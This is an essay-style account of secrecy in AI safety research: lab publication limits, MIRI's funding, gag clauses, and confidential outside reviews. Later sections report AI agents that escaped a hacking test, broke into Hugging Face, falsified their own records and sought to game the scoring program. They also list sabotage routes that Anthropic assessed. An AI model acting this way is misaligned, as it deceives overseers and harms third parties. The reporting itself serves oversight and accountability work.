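When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it gave both safety and commercial reasons for withholding the model's full reasoning. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but users saw only a summary. OpenAI wanted to monitor the full version for signs of manipulation. It avoided training the model to make its reasoning presentable, because that could hide such signs, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage, since a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. Outside researchers lost a useful source of evidence about how the model reached its answers.

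Later disputes concerned research that employees wanted to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company under so much scrutiny, but that OpenAI's had become too strict for him. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to release economic research on the harm AI might do, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who resigned, told colleagues that his team was under pressure to advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was responsible for bringing the technology into the world.

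Kwon's argument might justify spending more money on solutions, but it is not a reason to withhold a finished study. The concern about information hazards that OpenAI raised in 2018 and 2023 does not apply, because an estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate does not help anyone train a model.

### Anthropic's division by subject

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it generally does not publish capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". But it has published a large amount of safety research, including most of its best-known work on interpretability. MIRI, by contrast, kept most of its alignment research secret.

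Dividing research by subject works only if someone can tell the subjects apart. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. It can make a model less harmful, but it also reduces the human labelling developers have to pay for and produces an assistant that customers find less evasive. Anthropic treated this as safety research. Under Conjecture's rules, it might have stayed secret, because an engineer could reasonably have called it a cheaper way to train a better product.

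Anthropic has more reason to keep capabilities research private than in its first years. It began selling access to its Claude models in 2023 and competes with OpenAI and Google for customers. The policy it adopted to avoid speeding up AI now also protects its trade secrets. The original reason may still be sincere, but Anthropic would probably withhold much of the same research even if it no longer worried about speeding up AI.

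### Which kinds of work come out

Safety methods, such as those in DeepMind's AGI safety paper and Anthropic's account of Constitutional AI, are the easiest kind of research to find. Developers are more guarded about the filters that protect a particular product, because someone who knew exactly what a filter detects could phrase a request to avoid it. This ordinary security reason applies only while the filter is in use.

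Laboratories publish some kinds of negative results more readily than others. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into parts that people can understand. A much simpler technique was better at recognizing harmful requests, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in future work. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum less than a week before the Financial Times described DeepMind's tighter rules. It saved other researchers from repeating the experiments and revealed nothing that would make Google's products look bad. The economic studies at OpenAI were negative in another sense, since they concerned damage that the company's own product might cause.

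Companies are also more willing to publish unflattering comparisons when their rivals do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and released the results together that August. Each reported faults in the other's models, including a tendency to flatter users. DeepMind's scientists had said that their company avoided both criticizing rivals and looking worse than them. A joint release partly solves this problem because neither company can accuse the other of hostility, but both still have to consent.

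Frontier laboratories now guard training details most closely. To study how a model's training data affects its behaviour, researchers need to know what the data was, but the leading companies have seldom disclosed this since GPT-4. Researchers often study smaller open models instead, without knowing whether the results carry over to frontier models.

Models that a company has built but not released are the least visible. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public learned what it could do. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to customers. Both companies used the interval to study their model's risks, and secrecy may have delayed competition. But companies normally publish system cards when they release a model, so a company that uses a model only internally has no set time to report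 on it. Its employees may rely on the model for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

### Counts and scores

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80, fewer than three a month across the three companies, and sorted them into nine approaches. They also identified approaches that companies had neglected and had little incentive to take up, including multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when many AI systems interact.

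*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use them, such as bias.

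The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The leading laboratories scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. The compilers had changed some of the questions and added several less open companies, so the 18-point fall overstates how much any one company's habits changed.

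None of these projects could count unpublished work, so the decline in published work on deployed models might mean that companies lost interest, or that their lawyers did not want the findings in print. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty without describing any rejected papers, by reporting how many safety papers its staff submitted for internal review each year, how many it approved and how long approval took.

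### Agreements that bind employees

When a company blocks a paper, its authors might still describe the findings to a colleague elsewhere or to a reporter. Employment contracts discourage this through confidentiality agreements, which forbid employees to reveal the company's private information, and nondisparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company even when it is based entirely on public facts. An engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement may say that her former employer takes too many risks, as long as she reveals no confidential information.

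In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, company shares they had already earned and which for many were worth far more than their salary. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change its exit documents. Within a week, OpenAI had dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. The exceptions were those whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticize.

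Altman said that OpenAI never carried out the threat, but the threat could still have had an effect. People who feared losing the money would have signed and kept quiet, so OpenAI would have had no reason to take anything back.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the subject. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports that every signatory still working at OpenAI remained anonymous. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. They asked companies to stop retaliating against employees who criticized them over risks, and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously.

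Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had also routinely put nondisparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but said it had never tied them to equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

Google DeepMind kept its clause much longer. Two researchers drew attention to it on 21 October 2026, after resigning over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch had objected to it in a formal complaint in September, without result. Other British employees then checked their contracts,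 and some found the same wording.

Dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging system. On 30 October, a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce it against people who had left. A few days later, a spokesperson said that contracts for new employees no longer restricted criticism after they leave. Existing contracts did not change. Current staff told The Washington Post that Google should remove the clause from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. An internal promise protects staff less than an amended contract does, because a later executive could withdraw the promise.

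Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer cannot use a confidentiality clause to prevent a protected disclosure. The employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several specified failings, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who revealed a dangerous test result might qualify, but one who said only that managers cared too little about alignment might not, because that is closer to an opinion. Few employees would want to test this in court, and one employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause must be meant to intimidate.

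Staff who want to raise concerns have different protections depending on their employer and country. OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped most of the clauses that restricted criticism, and a California law in force since January 2026 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers. At DeepMind in Britain, staff with older contracts have only Google's assurance and the whistleblowing law to protect them. All of these companies still have confidentiality agreements, so employees can say that they fear the technology but may be unable to describe the experiments behind their concerns.

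### How long companies took to disclose incidents in 2026

Laboratories can also be slow to disclose accidents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, entered an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the incident, more than half of that delay, and then between 10 and 40 days to notify the government, depending on which day in August it made the discovery. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period. Only the second reflects a choice about disclosure, and OpenAI may have spent some of it finding out what had happened.

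Google confirmed in September, after the press had reported it, that it had had an incident in May. At least three months passed between the incident and the confirmation. An outsider would need the date Google found out to tell how much of that delay came before the discovery and how much came after. The order of events also doesn't show whether Google would have disclosed the incident without the press report.

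Both cases are known because someone eventually disclosed them, so they don't show how long a typical delay is. Any incident that a company noticed and kept quiet is missing from the comparison.

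## How funders judged research they could not read

Companies can fund secret research from sales and investment, but MIRI depended mainly on donations, so its donors had to decide whether to pay for work they could not see. Its largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI hard to judge even when most of its research was public.

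### Five results under review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five, all from Agent Foundations. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, read the four results written up as papers, with two advisers assigned to each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and what it might do for AI safety.

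The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and asked the reviewers to keep confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on the result and reviewed it, but no outside reviewer saw it.

Most reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a proof-checking program can reason about programs like itself. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. One reader who knew doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford thought this comparison too harsh, and pointed out that making quick progress in an established field is easier than laying the groundwork for a new one.

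The advisers also doubted that the research would matter much even if it succeeded. They agreed it was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Dewey later gave this line of research around a 10% chance of being very helpful.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If so, a poor review was only weak evidence that the research was poor. Open Philanthropy recognized the problem but saw no better way to evaluate the work than reading it and talking at length to researchers.

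The grantmaker decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. The grantmaker also valued MIRI's early writing on alignment and its unusual approach, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. But it warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

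A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more AI safety grants since then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

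One favourable review is a narrow basis for raising a grant from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not normally give so much for that reason alone. Still, the episode shows how publication can change a funder's mind. Only two people could assess logical induction for Open Philanthropy while the work was confidential. Once MIRI published it, any specialist could read it, and one of them made a better case for MIRI than the 2016 reviewers had.

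### Larger grants, less to read

MIRI announced nondisclosure by default in November 2018. Three months later, its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, renewed its support. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded another $7,703,750, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then.

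Neither announcement mentions a new technical review. Both refer readers to the pros and cons in earlier write-ups. Those write-ups had assessed Agent Foundations, but MIRI was now working mainly on the undisclosed projects. In 2016, the grantmaker had hoped for a case that was easier to evaluate, but it was now giving more money while most of the research had become harder to evaluate.

A committee set the size of both grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes it as a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organizations. The members read material the organizations submitted and discussed how much more money each could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organizations, with the option of saving part of it for later, and each grant was the average of the amounts proposed.

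If three members want to give an organization $2 million, $3 million and $7 million, the average is $4 million, while a majority vote might settle on $3 million. Averaging gives weight to one member's strong enthusiasm, and the grantmaker chose it over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. But the final figure doesn't show whether the members broadly agreed or one of them raised the average, or what each member based their opinion on.

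Open Philanthropy acknowledged the committee's limits. It said it found it hard to understand each organization well enough to oversee it properly, and that it was doing less vetting than it would have liked. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations were. A donor who took the MIRI grants as proof that someone had checked the secret research would have been making this mistake. Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022 and gave the committee's work to two of its own teams.

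The public records give two figures for the 2020 grant, about $7.7 million and $6,243,750. The lower figure comes from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a page on the website of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In its April announcement, MIRI (2020) attributed the $1.46 million difference to a new partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership after prosecutors charged Delo. It never received any money from him, and Moskovitz and Tuna provided the full amount.

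With the second half of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. By December, MIRI's 2020 income also included $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks, and about $1.1 million from other donors, for a total of roughly $6.4 million. More than two-thirds of that total came from one grantmaker and depended on the judgement of a few committee members.

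MIRI had counted on $600,000 from a smaller funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity, but received $300,000. MIRI did not explain the shortfall, so the shortfall is not evidence that secrecy deterred the funder.

### A small donor's dilemma

Small donors had even less information. Some relied on the outside reviewer who had recalled MIRI's withheld result from 2010. Every year he compared AI safety charities by their research output relative to their budgets. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) told readers who only wanted to know which charities the reviewer favoured to search his report for its conclusions.

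This method did not work for an organization that had stopped publishing most of its output. In his 2018 review, he accepted that some research might have to stay secret, and did not want donors to pressure MIRI into releasing something dangerous. But a group might publish nothing because it had found nothing, because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. Charlatans could take advantage of donors who funded secret research on trust, but if donors refused to fund it, researchers would have a financial reason to disclose hazardous ideas.

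One of three solutions he considered was for donors to trust researchers of impeccable character whose moral code they understood. He did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organizations, met this standard. Even perfect honesty would not have been enough, because honest researchers can misjudge the value of their own work.

Large donors could instead read the secret research and vouch for it. This would also have guarded against honest mistakes, if the readers were competent and independent. The reviewer knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, but joked that one might exist in secret. Dewey and Christiano had done something similar on a small scale for the 2016 review, when they assessed logical induction in confidence. But a large donor's approval helps others only if they know what the donor examined, and the grantmaker's warning about its own vetting suggests that others often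 guessed wrong about this.

The reviewer also objected to the funder's practice of covering only about half of some charities' needs. Other donors then had to evaluate the charities themselves before filling the gap. This duplicates effort when a charity's work is published, and may be impossible when the work is secret.

He also suggested that MIRI employees might expose wrongdoing without revealing hazardous information. They might well have reported fraud, but a project can fail without any wrongdoing to report. Because of MIRI's internal secrecy, many of its researchers also could not have judged the whole program.

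The reviewer wrote his decisions in a simple letter code so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. He had donated to MIRI for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. In 2018 he decided he could no longer do so "in good faith" because of its lack of disclosure. He also counted its large budget and reserves against donating. He chose to support the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small nonprofit.

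He also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Retrospective payment protects donors from funding projects that produce nothing, but it would favour people who publish unless someone the donor trusts can inspect secret work.

In 2019, he again declined to support MIRI because of its lack of disclosure. He accepted that its researchers seemed intelligent and probably believed their work was important, but observed that talented, isolated teams had often spent years on pointless projects. That year he also planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and chooses the grants. A few months later, the fund gave MIRI $100,000, which may have included some of his money.

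He published further reviews in 2020 and 2021 using largely the same method. By 2021 he had several conflicts of interest, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing them all. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict involving any organization in the review. Donors who used his reports because they could not judge a charity themselves now also had to allow for conflicts he could not disclose.

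### What silence shows

An invented example with probabilities can make the donors' problem more precise. There are 100 research groups, half of them productive, and all follow the usual norm of publishing what they can. In a given year, a productive group has a 0.9 chance of publishing something worthwhile, and an unproductive one has a 0.3 chance of publishing something that looks worthwhile.

On average, 45 productive groups and 15 unproductive ones will publish, leaving 5 productive and 35 unproductive groups silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent group is productive is

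(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

For a group that publishes, the same calculation gives 0.75. A donor who started with no way to tell the groups apart now has good reason to prefer the ones that published.

If all 100 groups adopt nondisclosure by default and publish nothing, the donor cannot use silence to tell the 50 productive groups from the rest, so the probability that any one group is productive stays at 0.5. Silence no longer counts against a productive group, which is fair if the group has good reasons for secrecy. But the donor also loses the evidence that would have raised the estimate to 0.75 for a group that published. Only half of the groups the donor supports will be productive, compared with three-quarters of the publishing groups it would have supported under open norms.

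Without new evidence, donors decide which groups to fund by reputation. Suppose one donor puts the probability that a group is productive at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2. Suppose also that a productive group is three times as likely as an unproductive one to publish in any given year, and that the years are independent. If the group publishes in each of three years, the donors' estimates rise to about 0.99 and 0.87. If a policy stops the group from publishing, their estimates stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and they may disagree for years without either having a reason to change their mind.

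A group's decision to adopt secrecy might itself be evidence of whether it is productive. If 40% of unproductive groups adopted such a policy and only 20% of productive ones did, learning that a group had one would lower the probability that it was productive from one-half to one-third. The reviewer's worry about charlatans suggests a difference in this direction, since a group with nothing to show gains more from an excuse not to show it. If productive groups were more likely to adopt such policies, because they had found more that was dangerous, the probability would rise instead. Too few alignment organizations have adopted such policies for anyone to estimate these rates.

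A commenter on the 2019 review pointed out, in MIRI's favor, that it had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. That was a real result, so in that case MIRI's caution was not an excuse for having found nothing. This makes deliberate deception less likely, but it is weak evidence about whether the newer projects were any good.

MIRI also never stopped publishing entirely. A researcher whose work it funded thought it fair to judge organizations by their public output alone, but didn't think secrecy should disqualify them. All charities spend some money on things that bring no direct benefit, such as management, and donors can still compare the visible results with the total cost to get a minimum value for the organization. A donor who thinks the public research alone justifies MIRI's entire budget doesn't need to know what the rest achieved. But it is harder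 for public research to justify the whole budget as that budget grows and a larger share of it goes to secret work.

### Reputation, staff and private conversations

Donors who could not read the research had to look for other signs of its quality, such as MIRI's track record. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI considerable credit for having written about alignment in depth as early as 2001, when few others did. That record suggests good judgement about which problems matter, but it is weaker evidence that MIRI can build an alternative to gradient descent, which requires different skills.

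A track record is more useful when the new work resembles the old and its results are still visible. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) justifies a grant to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, partly with survey figures on how respondents first heard of effective altruism, a movement to do good as effectively as possible. The share who first heard of it from 80,000 Hours rose from 9% to 25%. The survey measured the organization's reach, not the quality of its advice, but it gave the fund a recent result to cite. Donors had no comparable measure of MIRI's undisclosed projects.

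Funders could more easily check the quality of MIRI's staff, because many had published before joining or had built software that others used. Good researchers are more likely to notice a mistake and to choose a promising approach. But they can also keep a doomed project going longer, because they will find partial results and plausible repairs where weaker researchers would give up.

Private conversations can show whether researchers understand the obvious objections and can explain why they chose one approach over another, but not whether a proof is correct or a program works. MIRI was generous with its time when the 2018 reviewer asked about its work, but he still did not feel able to donate. The commenter who defended MIRI had endorsed donating to it for years without understanding its technical research, because its general reasoning about AI risk seemed sound. "Embedded Agency" later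 convinced this commenter that the research made sense too.

The commenter also questioned how much outside checking MIRI had lost. Most academics and companies had ignored its work when it was open, and the few outsiders who engaged with it mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. The point holds for everyday criticism, but the reviews of 2016 and 2017 had affected MIRI's funding.

Conversations also favour people with personal connections, who may find it hard to be impartial. In a small field, those with the best access to a secretive group are often friends with its staff. The charity reviewer disclosed friendships with staff at MIRI and several other organizations. In an earlier review, he called the disclosures attached to the 2016 grant "painful to read" and said that analysts would normally not share a house with the people they assess or date their coworkers.

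Donors also had MIRI's reports on its own progress. The reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's 2019 admission that work had gone more slowly than expected, because he thought differences between organizations' reports mostly reflected how eager each was to sell itself. The commenter replied that a somewhat negative report did not look like salesmanship. The annual reports were among the commenter's main sources on MIRI's research, and without them there would have been a risk of learning only after five years that the staff had long considered the research doomed.

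In December 2020, MIRI announced that the project had largely failed. This announcement is more credible than MIRI's earlier optimism, because an organization has little to gain from inventing such a failure. It shows that MIRI's leaders were willing to report bad news once they recognized it, but donors could not tell from it whether the leaders had recognized the failure as early as an outsider would have. A group that was fooling itself, as the reviewer had feared, would not have known that it had a failure to report.

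MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, and said in a post that it would make its case to donors when its plans were firmer. In the same post, it announced a new $563,000 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The two-year grant from its largest donor still had about a year to run. Because that grant was for general support, MIRI could spend the rest on other research.

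## Outside reviewers with confidential access

MIRI's donors knew of no outsider who had read its hidden research and could vouch for it. Some frontier laboratories now show confidential material to a few outside reviewers, who publish an opinion on it. The laboratory can then keep the material secret without the public having to rely on its word alone.

The company usually chooses the reviewer and negotiates the terms. Their agreement sets out which documents, models and employees the reviewer may consult, and for how long. It also forbids the reviewer from revealing confidential details and normally lets the company read the review before publication. Some agreements let the company remove only specific details, while others let it block the whole review. If the company blocks a review and the reviewer isn't allowed to mention it, the public never learns that it took place.

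Readers can check a published review against the public evidence. For claims that public evidence can't confirm, they depend on the reviewer's competence and honesty, and on whether the company showed the reviewer everything that mattered.

### A review from start to finish

In 2025, Anthropic gave METR, which tests frontier models, both redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report to review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

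The two organizations repeated the exercise in early 2026 with a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered eight ways the model might sabotage people's work, such as hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models or deliberately doing safety research badly. It again judged the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that the model probably had no dangerous goals, and that if it had any, it was very unlikely to be able to hide them from Anthropic's tests.

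According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on 11 February Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report, including five passages it planned to withhold from the public. The team discussed the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and asked for more information on over two dozen points. It sent Anthropic a first review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and a day later METR submitted both its original review and an updated one for Anthropic's approval.

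On 12 March, METR published both versions of its review, which let readers see which objections it had withdrawn after Anthropic's revisions. The second version dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the dropped objections was that Anthropic did not make clear which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the revised draft, and promised a further review if any other changes affected its opinions.

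METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was uncertain whether the model could have hidden dangerous goals. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and METR thought Anthropic had not studied this possibility enough.

METR also criticized the evidence that the model's abilities were limited, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. METR found the original answers by reading the model's public system card carefully, so it didn't need confidential access to make this criticism.

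METR finished its review after the public had been using the model for weeks, too late to influence the decision to release it. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without those weeks of public use, which had brought no major incidents.

### How METR judged the redactions

METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted and whether the stated reasons were accurate. It also asked whether Anthropic had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

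Anthropic had attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found these labels broadly fair, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR would also have said that the safety redaction protected Anthropic's operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

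Anthropic's private answers to METR's questions seem to have mattered more. METR had made a significant objection about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It reduced the objection to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks. METR told its readers that the scan had failed on 4% of the training environments and that Anthropic's staff had given those a basic check by hand. METR also withdrew an objection after Anthropic explained why the new model refused less often than earlier models to help with safety research. METR did not publish the explanation.

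METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put this additional information in its report. This is a gap in the method, because a company can keep the number of redactions low by leaving sensitive material out of the draft. METR could confirm that the five hidden passages matched Anthropic's description, but not that Anthropic had told it everything relevant.

A mutual nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact METR's review or veto it entirely. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic's training had changed since the previous model, and reported no other redactions. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. METR wanted future agreements to drop the veto and keep only the right to redact.

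### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint report. OpenAI's report had 37 pages and the joint report had 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

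METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the joint work. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or its planned improvements. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

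OpenAI originally planned only a two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts, the records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and added about 200 during the visit. After a second visit, the reviewers warned that these transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the reviewers back and gave them more transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 and covered more than 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. The reviewers learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

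The reviewers would have missed this if they had written their report after the first visit. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more data, but it had no obligation to. The reviewers had offered to publish with the incomplete data if they could explain its limits.

The two reports agree on the main events. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part. The agents communicated through a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the reviewers worked with data from OpenAI and OpenAI used their findings in its own analysis. Hugging Face had separate evidence from its own systems, described in a July report. The date it gave for cutting off the agents matches the transcripts.

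The reports emphasize different motives. OpenAI wrote that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. The reviewers found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that most of the agents that joined the attack wanted to learn how the automatic scoring program worked so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Alignment researchers would want to know this, because an agent that tries to fool its examiner is more worrying than one that looks up an answer.

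OpenAI's report covered a longer period, starting in May, and described the company's own mistakes. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken control of a software service and shut it down. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents got out onto the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these failures. METR and Redwood could not assess the failures under their agreement and did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not tell readers whether OpenAI had listed every warning it missed.

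OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the reviewers had to paraphrase others. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

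On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR said that anyone thoroughly investigating such an incident should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, the reviewers could not run the main model, which the company had shut down after the attack.

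### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wanted outsiders to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

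Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team's six members have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. The team cannot see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, the design of the models. Anthropic can redact the team's findings only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. Anthropic also gave up the veto it had held over the Opus 4.6 review seven months earlier.

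Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

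OpenAI set narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations:

- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
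- Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

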